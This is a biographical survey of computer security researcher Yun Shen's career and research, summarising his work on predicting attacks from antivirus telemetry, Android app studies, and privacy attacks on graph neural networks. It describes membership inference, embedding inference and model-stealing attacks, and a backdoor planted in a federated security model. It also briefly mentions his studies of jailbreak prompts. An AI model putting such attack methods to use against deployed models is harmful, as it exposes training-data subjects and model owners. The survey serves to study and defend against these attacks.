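# Yun Shen: Career and Research in Computer Security and AI Misuse

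## Education and employers, from Hull to Flexera

Yun Shen is a computer security researcher who has spent most of his career in industry, first at HP and Symantec and later at NetApp and Flexera. People outside the field are most likely to know his name from "Do Anything Now", a 2023 study he wrote with four co-authors. It examines jailbreak prompts, which users write to make a language model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

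He came to language models late. His doctorate was on searching documents, and his first research job involved matching untidy records. Then, for roughly ten years from 2012, he worked at an antivirus company on the attack data it gathered from its customers. He co-wrote nearly all of his published work, much of it with the same few academics.

### Hull: a thesis on searching XML

Shen earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Sichuan University in China, according to *Yun Shen*, an undated staff biography from NortonLifeLock, the company that Symantec became. He began a doctorate at the University of Hull, in England, in 2001 and finished the thesis in January 2005. In *Accelerating Data Retrieval Steps in XML Documents*, Shen (2005) thanks his supervisor, Bing Wang, for choosing the topic.

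XML is a text format that stores data as a tree of labelled items. Writers choose their own labels, so one bookseller may list a book's creator under "author" and another under "writer", and the two may nest the publisher's name at different depths. Shen wanted a program that would group such documents together. Older methods counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another, but couldn't detect when two different labels meant the same thing. Shen instead broke each document into components, compared their names, positions in the tree and contents, and grouped documents with similar components. A search could then skip groups irrelevant to the query.

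A query such as "find a person aged 18 who lives in postcode HU6 7RX" is a small tree that the computer has to find inside a much larger one, the document. Without an index, this problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the trees grow. Shen turned both the document and the query into sequences of numbers and proved that finding the query in the document amounts to finding one sequence inside the other. His algorithms matched the query as a whole, while rival methods split it into paths and then had to join the partial answers. He also showed that ViST, the existing index he mainly compared his work with, could return false matches.

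The remaining problem was that documents change. This kind of index gives every item a span of numbers, with room for items that might later be added beneath it, and the numbering breaks when a span fills up. Shen used Bayesian inference to set the size of each span. He started from an estimate of how much material that kind of item usually holds, then corrected it using the document's contents. In his tests, this worked better than spans of fixed size.

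Shen also published each of the three parts as a conference paper with Wang, in 2003, 2004 and 2005, according to the *Yun Shen* page on dblp, a large public bibliography of computer science. The thesis does not cover security, but Shen returned at Bristol, and again at Symantec, to its question of how alike two messy things are.

### Bristol and HP Labs

Shen next worked at the University of Bristol, doing government-funded research on intelligence analysis. NortonLifeLock doesn't name the funder or give the years. He published papers with Trevor Martin, his main co-author in this period, from 2005 to 2010.

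Analysts in this line of work often have to combine records kept in different forms. Two databases may file the same incident under "robbery" and "street crime", and spell its address differently. Fuzzy matching returns a degree between 0 and 1 instead of the yes or no of ordinary matching, so a record can belong mostly to one category and slightly to another, and a near miss counts as a partial match. A 2008 journal paper by Martin, Shen and Ben Azvine applies the idea to "fuzzy grammar fragments", which are patterns for short stretches of text, such as postal addresses, that also accept text that fits only in part. In other papers, the group looked for association rules, meaning regularities of the form "records in this category tend also to fall in that one", across classification schemes with different categories. In 2009 Martin and Shen presented mTRACK, which monitors how such relations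 change over time. Shen was still using this kind of rule in 2014, when he was at Symantec and published an analysis of Twitter data with Xin Fu.

His first papers with the HP researchers Siani Pearson and Miranda Mowbray date from 2009, so he had probably joined HP Labs in Bristol by then, although his papers with Martin continued to appear for another year. At HP he worked on privacy technology and on the infrastructure of cloud computing, in which customers store and process their data on a provider's machines.

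The best-known result is software that sits between the customer and the provider. Pearson, Shen and Mowbray (2009) describe it in *A Privacy Manager for Cloud Computing*. They designed it to lower the risk that someone steals or misuses a customer's private data, and to help the provider comply with privacy law. They compared several architectures and worked through the case of online photographs, whose metadata (the descriptive details stored with a picture) can be private even when the picture is not.

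One of its features is obfuscation. The software scrambles the private data with a key that the provider never receives, the provider computes on the scrambled version, and the software unscrambles the answer. For example, a firm that wants a cloud service to add up its monthly sales can multiply every figure by a secret number, upload the results, and divide the total that comes back by the same number. The provider never sees the true figures, but it can still see that sales in March were double those in February, which full encryption would hide. Obfuscation also works only if the service can do its job on scrambled input, and many services cannot.

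The paper won the best paper award at CloudCom 2009, the first International Conference on Cloud Computing, according to the IMDEA Networks speaker biography *Dr. Miranda Mowbray*. The same three researchers published a longer journal article on obfuscation in 2012, the year Shen left for Symantec.

### Symantec and the Norton Research Group

Symantec sold antivirus software, and its researchers had telemetry, the activity reports that security software on customers' machines sends back to its maker. University researchers mostly lack such data. In 2016 Shen, Yufei Han and two colleagues tested a method for spotting malicious files on 567 million real download events. The method builds a network from the download records and spreads suspicion along its links, so a file gets a bad reputation from what it is connected to. It does not examine a file's code or watch the file run. Its computing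 time grows only in proportion to the number of items in the network, which matters with data of this size.

Shen's other early papers at Symantec are also practical. He and Olivier Thonnard built MR-TRIAGE (2014), which groups very large security data sets by several criteria at once and spreads the work over many machines. He and Han worked on spear phishing, the sending of deceptive emails to chosen victims. They described each email by four kinds of features, linked similar emails, and used a few known examples to work out which campaign the rest came from. He also studied people who "root" their Android phones to remove the manufacturer's restrictions.

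Another 2016 paper with Han uses embeddings, which recur through the rest of Shen's work. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for an item, such as a word, an account or a security alert. A program learns the numbers from data so that items used in similar ways get similar numbers. A computer can then measure the distance between two alerts as it would between two points on a map.

Shen's first paper with the academic Gianluca Stringhini followed in 2017, and with it his work began to reach the conferences that count most in the field. Security researchers publish their main results at conferences more than in journals, and four of these have the highest standing:

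- the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS)
- the USENIX Security Symposium
- the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS)
- the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy

Shen first published at CCS in 2018, at USENIX Security in 2019, at NDSS in 2021 and at the IEEE symposium in 2022. NortonLifeLock lists the spear-phishing paper under CCS 2016, but this appears to be a mistake. dblp lists it, with page numbers, under SAC 2016, the Symposium on Applied Computing, a different and less selective event with a confusingly similar abbreviation.

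"Symantec", "NortonLifeLock" and "Norton" on Shen's papers all refer to one continuous job. In November 2019 Symantec sold its name and its business with corporate customers to the chipmaker Broadcom. The remaining consumer business, built on the Norton antivirus products, became NortonLifeLock. Its researchers, formerly part of Symantec Research Labs, became the NortonLifeLock Research Group, or Norton Research Group.

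He also has patents. NortonLifeLock credits him with "several", while InfoconDB's *Yun Shen*, a speaker's biography in a database of security conferences, lists "30+ granted US patents". The two texts are otherwise nearly identical, so the higher figure is probably an update of the lower one. Neither text identifies the patents, and the higher figure comes from a speaker's biography rather than a patent register, so it is best taken as approximate.

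### NetApp, Flexera and a possible return to HP

The title pages of preprints, the versions of papers that authors post online, place Shen's next change of jobs around the turn of 2022. *Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) listed him at the Norton Research Group in October 2021, as did *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2021) that December. By April 2022, *Finding MNEMON* (2022), of which he is first author, listed NetApp, a data storage company, as the leading affiliation, with a footnote stating that part of the work was done at NortonLifeLock. He may have left Norton somewhat before December, because authors often keep the affiliation under which they did the research.

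All three papers came from Shen's collaboration with Yang Zhang and Michael Backes of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, Germany. The collaboration began producing papers in 2021 and continued after Shen's job at Norton and the next one had both ended.

Flexera, based in Itasca, Illinois, sells software that helps companies track and reduce their technology spending. On 3 March 2025 NetApp (2025) announced that Flexera had completed its purchase of Spot, NetApp's business for controlling the cost of cloud computing. Flexera's name appeared on Shen's papers two months later. He may well have moved to Flexera with Spot, but this is an inference from the dates. The NetApp executive quoted in the announcement mentions Spot's employees only as a group, and no source identifies Shen as one of them.

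*The Ripple Effect* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the first of the Flexera papers, lists Yun Shen at CISPA and Yang Zhang at Flexera. Two affiliation numbers must have been swapped, since the papers before and after it list Zhang at CISPA. *When GPT Spills the Tea* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a month later, lists Yun Shen at Flexera, as do *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) in August, *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026, and *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) in April 2026.

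*The Challenge of Identifying the Origin of Black-Box Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) was first posted in March 2025, but a later copy lists Shen at Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). The later copy's abstract matches the one in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research, which lists the paper under 2026 on its author page for Yun Shen. He may therefore have changed jobs again during 2026. HPE is one of the two companies formed when his former employer HP split in 2015, so he would be returning to part of his old company. The evidence for this move is weak because it comes from a single title page, and Flexera remains the last employer that several papers confirm.

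While working for NetApp and Flexera, Shen published research on jailbreak prompts and on machine-learning models that leak information, subjects outside both companies' business. A company's name on these papers shows only that it employed him, not that it commissioned the research or shares its conclusions.

### Other researchers named Yun Shen

Yun Shen is a common name, and a search for it returns work by many people. The editors of dblp state that their page under the name is "not intended to be the bibliography of an actual person". The earliest paper listed there, on medical CT scanning, dates from 2000, a year before Shen began his doctorate. Others cover wind farms, drones, credit scoring, flood reports and video streaming. The page also includes several papers on risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, by a different Yun Shen who worked with Klaus Obermayer.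 Any profile or citation count compiled automatically from the name alone risks mixing these people's work, so a total for "Yun Shen" may be far too high for the researcher described here.

An affiliation with one of his known employers, a co-author he is known to work with, or a place on NortonLifeLock's list of his publications can help identify a paper as his. The list is the evidence for the 2014 Twitter paper, since its co-author Xin Fu does not appear on his other papers. Subject matter is a poor guide because another Yun Shen, who publishes with Jie Cui and Hong Zhong, also works on security, protecting the networks that link a car's electronic parts.

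Shen's authorship of some papers is less certain. A November 2025 preprint on jailbreaking language models with game-theory scenarios lists a Yun Shen among its eleven authors. The only other name familiar from Shen's earlier papers is Xinlei He, who co-wrote several of them. The paper is probably Shen's, since the topic also fits, but that one co-author is the only direct link to him.

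## Predicting attacks from security logs: the work with Gianluca Stringhini

Symantec's intrusion prevention software logs an alert, called a security event, whenever activity on a customer's machine matches a signature, the stored pattern of a known attack. Security companies already used these events to detect attacks in progress. Shen and Gianluca Stringhini, a computer scientist at Boston University, argued that events from millions of machines also show which steps attackers tend to take together, and so what an attacker who has already started will do next.

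Stringhini is the first author of *Marmite*, his first paper with Shen. On the five main papers that followed, Shen is listed first and Stringhini last, the usual place for the senior academic. The order of names doesn't show who had which idea. They also worked together on *Finding MNEMON*, which is about leaks from trained models.

### Marmite: judging files by their connections

Stringhini, Shen, Yufei Han and Xiangliang Zhang presented their program in *Marmite* (2017). It classifies a file by its links in a graph of downloads, like Shen's 2016 method for spotting malicious files, which Alabdulmohsin, Han and colleagues describe in *Content Agnostic Malware Detection in Heterogeneous Malicious Distribution Graph*. In a small example from *Marked for Disruption* (2021), a study of malware delivery, File A comes from one web address and, once on the machine, fetches File B from another.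 Each file and address is a point in the graph, and links connect those that took part in the same download.

Most files in a graph like this have no verdict. In *Marked for Disruption*, the researchers could label only 4.83% of files as malicious and 1.64% as harmless. Marmite spreads the reputations of known files along the links. If all links counted equally, an unknown file linked to two bad servers and one good one would score two-thirds bad, and that score would then affect its neighbours in the next round. Marmite also keeps a Bayesian measure of confidence in each estimate.

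Security companies have used the same principle. *Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) lists several industry tools built on "guilt by association", including Polonium and AESOP.

Marmite's more interesting result is that its performance held up over time. It reached an average G-mean of 0.94 over ten days and 200 million downloads. Six months later, with no further tuning, it did about as well on 660 million downloads. The G-mean is the square root of the share of bad files caught multiplied by the share of good files cleared, so a program that clears everything scores zero. A score of 0.94 still allows many mistakes. If both shares were 0.94, Marmite would wrongly flag six in every hundred harmless files.

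### Tiresias: guessing the next event

Marmite classifies files. In *TIRESIAS*, Shen, Mariconti and colleagues (2018) took on the harder problem of predicting the exact security event that a machine will record next. Earlier systems had mostly predicted yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a company would suffer a breach.

Tiresias first sorts each machine's events by time into a single sequence. It then feeds the sequence into a recurrent neural network, which takes in one item at a time and carries a memory forward. In the most common kind, numerical gates control how much old memory to keep, how much of the new event to add, and how much to pass on. Tiresias uses a variant by Kamil Rocki with an array of four memory cells, only one of which is active at each step. Shen and colleagues chose this design because a machine's log mixes separate attacks with unrelated noise.

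The network gives every possible next event a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of event *j* = exp(score of *j*) ÷ the sum of exp(score) over all events

If there were only three possible events, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Tiresias predicts the most probable event. When the real event arrives, Tiresias adds it to the memory whether or not the prediction was right, so one mistake doesn't disrupt later predictions.

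Finally, a monitor tracks precision, here the share of predictions that turn out right. If precision drops below a threshold, the system retrains, which took about ten hours. The paper gives no specific threshold, but its example of a drop that might call for retraining is from 16 November 2017, when precision was on average 6.9% lower than on 8 November.

The data consisted of 3.4 billion events from 27 days between November 2017 and February 2018, with about 740,000 machines reporting each day. There were 4,495 types of event, so a random guess would almost never be right. The researchers trained Tiresias on some machines and tested it on others. For each test machine, they hid the last event and had Tiresias predict it from the earlier ones.

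They compared Tiresias with three simpler methods on data from five days in November. A Markov chain predicts the next event from only the last one, and a 3-gram model uses the last two. The third method, spectral learning, is a more mathematical way of modelling sequences.

| Method | Precision, lowest to highest day |
|---|---|
| Spectral learning | 0.01–0.05 |
| Markov chain | 0.52–0.62 |
| 3-gram | 0.54–0.67 |
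| Tiresias | 0.81–0.83 |

Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to longer memory and better filtering of noise. Longer memory is a plausible reason, since the 3-gram model mostly beat the Markov chain too. They could not simply extend the chain, because with 4,495 event types there are about 91 billion possible runs of three events. They did not test an ordinary recurrent network, so the results don't show how much the special memory array contributes.

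The paper's headline precision of "up to 0.93" comes from a different test, on days in early 2018. Models trained the previous November scored about 0.82 on 8 November and 0.93 on 8 February. The authors traced this odd improvement to December, when one of the three most common alerts became about ten times rarer, probably because companies had installed patches. Models trained in January did hardly better on the February days than those trained in November. This suggests that the later days were easier to predict and that 0.82 is the fairer figure to compare with the simpler methods.

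Tiresias also had to handle attacks in progress. In one case, a script probed web servers for flaws in Apache software and then tried exploits against other programs. The steps came in a different order on each machine, with unrelated alerts in between. The researchers had Tiresias predict every event in turn on 200 randomly chosen machines, and it was right 94% of the time in February and 81% in December.

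### What the alerts leave out

The main objection to this work is that a model trained on alerts can predict only alerts. Attacks that have no signature, or that another security product has already stopped, do not appear in the data. Shen and colleagues accept this, but reply that security companies employ analysts and threat intelligence systems to find new attacks and write signatures for them, and that Tiresias can then be retrained within a day. This shortens the time during which Tiresias cannot predict a new attack, but someone still has to discover the attack first. Shen and colleagues also concede that Tiresias may miss rare events because it has too few examples to learn from.

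Tiresias can also predict only events that the software already recognises. In the Apache case, the software blocked the steps one by one and the attack appears to have failed. A prediction could still help a company decide which flaw to patch first, or judge from an attack's early steps how serious it will become. The Tiresias paper proposes both uses but tests neither. It also doesn't measure how much warning a defender would get, or whether anyone could act on it in time.

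The claim to predict the attacker's "exact actions" is also a little too strong, because Tiresias cannot follow one person's plan. Several attackers may be probing one machine at once, and Tiresias predicts the next alert, whichever of them causes it.

### ATTACK2VEC: events as words

Tiresias predicts the next event but does little to show an analyst how events are related. In *ATTACK2VEC*, Shen and Stringhini (2019) borrowed a method from the study of language, based on the observation that words used in similar contexts tend to have related meanings. They treated each alert as a word and each machine's log as a sentence, so alerts that appear in similar contexts may be steps of the same attack.

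They took one day of data a week for 102 weeks, from December 2016 to November 2018. Each snapshot held about 190 million alerts on average, and there were 8,087 types of event in all. For each pair of events they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict:

PMI(A, B) = log [ p(A, B) ÷ ( p(A) × p(B) ) ], with negative values set to zero

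Here p(A) is the frequency of event A, and p(A, B) is the frequency with which A and B occur close together in a log. Suppose that in 1,000 windows, or short stretches of log, A occurs in 50, B in 40 and both in 20. If A and B were unrelated, they would occur together in 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002 of the windows, or two. They occur together in 10 times as many, so the score is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3.

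The scores for one week fill a table of 8,087 rows and columns. ATTACK2VEC compresses this table into an embedding of 50 numbers per event, so that the dot product of two events' embeddings approximates their score. It fits all the weeks together, with a penalty for changes from one week to the next. An event's embedding therefore changes little unless attackers start using the event differently, and an analyst can follow it over time.

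One example is a flaw in Apache Struts, a toolkit for building websites. For three weeks after its disclosure in July 2017, the alerts around it kept changing, as though attackers were trying different approaches. The pattern then settled and was stable by the tenth week. Attempts to exploit a flaw in Drupal, a program for managing websites, first appeared in 2018 alongside probes of rival programs. About eight weeks later, they were part of attacks aimed at Drupal itself.

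ATTACK2VEC's data first showed the attack pattern of a Mirai variant 72 weeks before security researchers described it. Mirai is malicious software that takes over internet-connected devices such as cameras. In March 2017, attempts to exploit another Struts flaw clustered with three attacks on cameras, video recorders and routers. Shen and Stringhini traced the alerts and found that, on one day, 701 internet addresses were the source of all four kinds. Many such addresses belonged to home internet providers, which suggested a network of hijacked devices. The Mirai variant that researchers later described used exactly these four attacks.

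This is good evidence that the pattern was real and visible early, but weaker evidence that ATTACK2VEC would have raised an alarm in 2017. The program fitted all 102 weeks together, so its results for March 2017 depended partly on data from 2018. Shen and Stringhini also chose to examine a flaw already well known for its role in the Equifax data breach. A fair test would give the program only the data available each week and count false alarms as well as successes. Shen and Stringhini warn that rare events can produce misleading changes. Weekly snapshots can also miss an attack that starts and ends within days.

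### Harmful apps on Android phones

In *Understanding Worldwide Private Information Collection on Android*, Shen, Vervier and Stringhini (2021) studied 2.1 million apps on 17.3 million Android devices over 21 months. The security company had analysed the apps on its own systems to find which of 22 kinds of private information each could send out, and to which internet domains. Its software on customers' phones reported which of these apps were installed.

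The authors report that 87.2% of devices send private information to at least five domains. They inferred this from the presence of at least one app known to do so, because the phone software could not inspect network traffic. They call their figures a lower bound because the company's analysis will have missed some collection. That is reasonable, but the method could also overcount, for example if someone installs an app and never opens it.

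Domains in the United States received 62% of the information flows and those in China 7%. The researchers also found that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, had made little difference after it took effect in May 2018. The American share of flows from Europe was 68% before and 66% after. But these shares would be the same if every company had halved its collection, so they are better evidence of where the data goes than of how much companies collect.

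Android doesn't let security apps remove other apps, so they can only warn the user after a harmful one is installed. In *ANDRuspex*, Shen and Stringhini (2021) proposed predicting harmful installations in order to warn people beforehand. They found that users had installed 93.1% of the harmful apps themselves, often after a suggestion from an app store, and reasoned that people with similar apps would make similar mistakes.

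ANDRuspex builds a graph linking phones to the harmful apps on them and takes random walks through it. A walk might go from one phone to a game on it, to another phone with the same game, and on to a wallpaper app on that second phone. The wallpaper app becomes a candidate for installation on the first phone, with longer walks counting for less. ANDRuspex learns an embedding for every phone and app from these walks, and a separate model uses the embeddings to predict whether a given phone will install a given app.

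The system was trained on six days of data from March 2019 and tested on the seventh. It identified 99.4% of the installations at a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. The best rival method identified 89.3%, and a method based only on app popularity identified 9.9%.

The test was easier than real use would be. Half of its phone-and-app pairs were real installations, and the other half had not occurred. A real phone could install any of about 99,000 harmful apps in the data but will install very few of them. If ANDRuspex checked every app against every phone, a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about ten false warnings per phone. The researchers plan to warn only people who have just installed a harmful app, and only about related apps. This should reduce the number of false warnings, but they didn't test by how much. ANDRuspex also can't predict an app that nobody has identified as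 harmful.

Outsiders cannot easily check these results, or those of Tiresias and ATTACK2VEC, because the telemetry belongs to the company. Shen and Stringhini say that other researchers can generate artificial graphs with the same size and spread of popular and rare apps. These would be enough to check the program's speed but not to confirm the 99.4%, because the predictions depend on which apps real people install together, which an artificial graph would not reproduce.

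A third study makes the plan to warn users look less promising. In *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps*, Shen, Vervier and Stringhini (2021) followed harmful apps on 11.7 million devices for 416 days. After a warning, the apps stayed on the phone for an average of 24 days according to the paper's abstract, or about 20 according to its introduction. Samsung's own transfer tool also moved 14,000 harmful apps to new Samsung phones, where they stayed for 93 days on average. If people ignore warnings about apps they already have, they may well ignore warnings about apps they want. The authors suggest that people may be tired of alerts, and they call for better ones.

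Harmful apps lasted an average of 77 days on Google Play and 34 days on other app stores. The researchers could not see the stores directly, so they measured the time between the first and last new installations among the company's customers. If fewer of those customers use a store, fewer installations are recorded, and that alone can make apps there appear to last for less time. The difference therefore does not establish that Google is slower to remove harmful apps.

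### Cerberus: prediction without pooling the data

All of these systems need customers to send their records to one company. Many organisations would rather not, since a list of attacks on a network reveals a good deal about its weak points. In *Cerberus*, Naseri, Shen and colleagues (2022) tested whether organisations could predict events together while each kept its own records. Mohammad Naseri of University College London led the work, and Stringhini was again a co-author.

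Cerberus uses federated learning. Each organisation trains a copy of the same recurrent network on its own events and sends only the resulting model parameters to a central server. The server averages them and sends the result back for another round of training. The researchers simulated this with 35 million events from nearly 5,000 organisations.

Protecting privacy with federated learning lowered precision to 0.69, from 0.84 when all the data was in one place. Organisations that had already seen every kind of event contributed the most to the shared model but gained little from it, so they would have the least reason to join.

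Sharing a model also lets a dishonest participant tamper with it. Attackers who controlled 1% of the participants could plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give a wrong prediction they chose, and it worked 94% of the time. Overall precision fell only from 0.69 to 0.65, so the other participants might never notice. Limiting how far any one participant could change the model largely stopped the attack.

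Keeping each organisation's records on its own systems did not make them entirely safe either. When only a few organisations took part, an attacker could work out from the shared model whether a particular record had been in someone's training data. The most promising defence was to add random noise to the model's updates, but with so few participants, the defence needed so much noise that the model never learned to predict.

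## What trained models leak: the work with Yang Zhang and Michael Backes

By the time Cerberus appeared in 2022, Shen had spent more than a year studying what trained models leak with Yang Zhang and Michael Backes of CISPA. In their papers, they argue that outsiders can learn about a model's training data from its answers or from the embeddings it produces, and can copy a model just by querying it.

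The four main papers on what trained models leak are about graphs, such as networks of friends or of products bought together. Companies use graphs to recommend products, detect fraud and predict how drugs will interact. Much of the data is private or expensive to collect.

### How a graph neural network works

Suppose that five people use a music service. Ana, Ben and Cara are all friends with one another, Cara is also friends with Dan, and Dan is friends with Eve. The service knows how many hours of jazz each person plays in a week. A very simple graph neural network replaces each person's number with the average of that number and their friends' numbers, then does the same again:

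| | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After one round | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| After two rounds | 5.67 | 5.67 | 4.75 | 2.67 | 1.5 |

After two rounds, Eve's number depends partly on Cara, who is not Eve's friend. A real network starts with hundreds or thousands of facts about each item and learns from examples how to weight them. The final numbers for each item are called its embedding. A last step turns the embedding into probabilities, such as a 70% chance that Eve will like a new jazz album.

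Common designs differ mainly in how they combine the neighbours. GraphSAGE can average them, as in the example, while GIN adds them up and GAT learns which neighbours matter most. The papers on membership inference and model stealing test all three designs, using "inductive" networks, which can classify items that were not in their training data.

### Was this person in the training data?

A model is usually more confident about items from its training data than about new ones. Membership inference uses this difference to judge whether a particular item was in the training data. The attacker first trains a similar model on other data to learn how the probabilities differ between training items and new ones, then queries the target model about the item and checks the probabilities it returns. If the training data came from a support network for people with a certain illness, finding someone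 in it would reveal that the person probably has the illness.

*Node-Level Membership Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2021) is the earliest of Shen's joint papers with Zhang and Backes. It tested these attacks on three citation networks of research papers and one network of users of the music service LastFM. Half of the items in each test came from the training data, so guessing would be right half the time.

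When the attacker queried the model about an item without its links, the attack was right 65% to 80% of the time. Supplying everything within two links of the item improved the model's predictions but lowered the attack's accuracy to between 59% and 72%. He and colleagues suggest that this is because a new item may have neighbours from the training data, which make the model more confident about the new item. Combining the two kinds of query usually worked best, and reached 82.5% accuracy in one test.

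The attacker doesn't need data that resembles the target's. Against a model trained on a citation network, an attacker who prepared with data on LastFM users was right 74% of the time, compared with 77% for one who prepared with papers from the same citation network.

These figures would be much worse for the attacker if few of the people checked were in the training data. If 100 of the 10,000 people checked were members, an attack that is right 80% of the time about both members and non-members would correctly flag 80 people and wrongly flag 1,980. Only about 4% of those flagged would be members. The attack is therefore better suited to confirming an existing suspicion than to searching a whole population.

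The attack worked better on items that had few links, sat in tightly connected neighbourhoods, or were similar to their neighbours. It also worked better on models that did much better on their training data than on new data, a problem called overfitting. A month earlier, Olatunji, Nejdl and Khosla (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, had independently shown that such attacks work, but they argued that graph structure contributes more to the leak than overfitting. The two findings are compatible, since He and colleagues found that both structure and overfitting matter.

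The two groups disagree more about defences. As a defence, He and colleagues added random links to the training graph. With 20 times as many links added, the attack's accuracy on the LastFM data fell from 69% to 58%, but the model's accuracy also fell, from 82% to 73%. Olatunji and colleagues report two defences that reduced the attacker's success by up to 60% without harming the model's performance.

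He and colleagues also had the model return only its top answer, without probabilities. In one test, this cut the attack's accuracy from 77% to 54%, close to guessing. But He and colleagues did not test an attack that needs only the top answer, although other researchers had already built such attacks on other kinds of model. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Node-Level Graph Neural Networks* (2022) later covered this kind of attack on graph neural networks, so hiding the probabilities is not a safe defence.

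Research on the role of links continued in 2026 with *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks*, which defines a model's input for an item as the item's features and label together with its neighbourhood and its neighbours' features. The input for the same item can therefore depend on which neighbours are included.

### What embeddings reveal

An owner who wants to keep a graph private may share only embeddings, for example by uploading them to an online visualization tool. In the inference attacks paper, Zhang and colleagues studied what seems the safest case, where a single embedding of 192 numbers represents a whole graph, such as a molecule. They assumed the attacker could query the program that made the embedding and had similar graphs to practise on. They tested three attacks on two collections of protein graphs and three of molecular graphs.

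The first attack estimates basic facts about the hidden graph, such as its size. On one protein collection, it correctly placed the number of items in the upper or lower half of the range 90% of the time, compared with 54% for a guess based on the average of similar graphs. Finer estimates were less accurate. When the embedding was a plain average over all the items, the attack sometimes did little better than guessing.

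The second attack tries to determine whether the hidden graph contains a particular piece, such as a chemical structure. Zhang and colleagues scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a piece from the graph higher than one that isn't in it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best result was 0.98, for pieces containing 80% of the graph's items, but scores were only 0.64 to 0.70 on one molecule collection with one embedding method. The false pieces came from other graphs in the same collection, so the test doesn't show whether an attacker could distinguish two close variants of one drug.

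The third attack tries to rebuild the graph, but it produces one with similar overall statistics rather than an exact copy. It works only on graphs with tens of items, which is enough for many molecules but not for a social network. Its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of items, so a graph twice as large takes 16 times as long.

As a defence, the researchers added random noise to the embeddings before sharing them. A moderate amount of noise greatly weakened the attack that looks for pieces of a graph, while the embeddings remained almost as useful for classifying graphs.

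*Finding MNEMON* is about a different kind of release, in which each item in the graph has its own embedding. The attacker has only the table of embeddings and a rough idea of where it came from, for example that it describes Facebook users, and cannot query the program that made it. An employee might leak such a table, a contractor might misuse it, or someone might leave it in a file that anyone with the link can open.

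MNEMON first estimates how many links a typical item has from public networks of the same kind. It then learns which embeddings count as close, links those items, and repeatedly corrects the result. In its best test, on a citation network, 58% of the links it predicted were real, and it found 64% of the real links. That is far better than chance, since only about 1 in 700 pairs of papers in that network are linked.

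However, much of this success comes from the embeddings rather than MNEMON. On a measure that combines the two percentages, MNEMON scored 0.61 in the same test, while a standard method that links each item to its nearest neighbours scored 0.52. On Facebook data, MNEMON's advantage was only 2% to 8%, and it was worse than the standard method at matching the number of triangles (groups of three people who are all friends). A company that shares embeddings of its users is therefore exposed even to an attacker who uses only the standard method.

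This leak is hard to prevent because it comes from the property that makes embeddings useful. A company can use them to suggest new friends because connected people have similar embeddings, and an attacker can guess existing friendships for the same reason. When the researchers added enough noise to cut MNEMON's score from 0.49 to 0.09, the embeddings' precision at predicting links also fell, from 0.88 to 0.76. With half as much noise, precision was 0.87, but MNEMON still scored 0.40. Using shorter embeddings made little difference.

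### Copying the model

In model stealing, an attacker copies a model by sending it queries and training a new model to reproduce its answers. This can save the cost of building the original. A close copy also lets the attacker look for the original's mistakes without sending it suspicious queries.

In the model stealing paper, Shen and colleagues tested six situations. The model returned probabilities, embeddings, or only each item's position on a two-dimensional plot. In each case, the attacker either knew the links between the items in the queries or had to guess them. The table gives the accuracy of the original models and the copies on one of the six datasets, a network of medical papers called Pubmed.

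| | GIN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 91% | 91% |
| Copy from embeddings | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Copy from probabilities | 88% | 87% | 87% |
| Copy from map positions | 82% | 74% | 84% |
| Copy from map positions, links unknown | 84% | 74% | 85% |

Attackers who didn't know the links did about as well as those who did, and sometimes better. Shen and colleagues think this is because real links can be incomplete or misleading, while the attacker's program chooses links that help it classify the items. Map positions were much less useful on some other datasets, where copies lost more than 20 percentage points.

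In these tests, the attacker already has the correct label for every item in the queries. In the main tests, the attacker also has 30% of the dataset, while the owner trained the original model on only 20%. Someone with that much labelled data could build a decent model without stealing one.

Two further results suggest that the queries did help. The copies that Shen and colleagues made from probabilities agreed with the original on 90% to 92% of Pubmed items, compared with 82% for a copy made by an earlier attack that never queries the original. In another test, cutting the queries from 27% of the dataset to 3% lowered a copy's accuracy only from 87% to 84%. This result is more convincing, because at 3% the attacker had much less data than the owner.

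Shen and colleagues tested random noise as a defence here too, but it did little to stop the copying, and they left better defences to future work. Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) have since reported an attack that makes more accurate copies with fewer queries than the method they compared it with, in *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*.

In all four papers, the researchers attacked models they had trained themselves. The results show that the leaks exist, but not how easily someone could exploit them in a commercial service, whose operator might limit queries or notice an unusual number of them. Outsiders can check this work much more easily than Shen's studies of Symantec telemetry, because the datasets are public and the researchers released their code for the model stealing paper and for the attacks on whole-graph embeddings.

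### Who did what

Three of the four papers appeared in 2022 at USENIX Security, the IEEE symposium and CCS, all leading security conferences. dblp lists the membership inference paper only as a preprint. MNEMON brings together Shen's two main collaborations, since Zhang, Backes and Gianluca Stringhini are all authors.

Yufei Han, Shen's former Symantec colleague, co-wrote the model stealing paper and MNEMON, but not Shen's first two papers with the CISPA group, from February and October 2021. Han may have introduced Shen to the group, though no source shows this.

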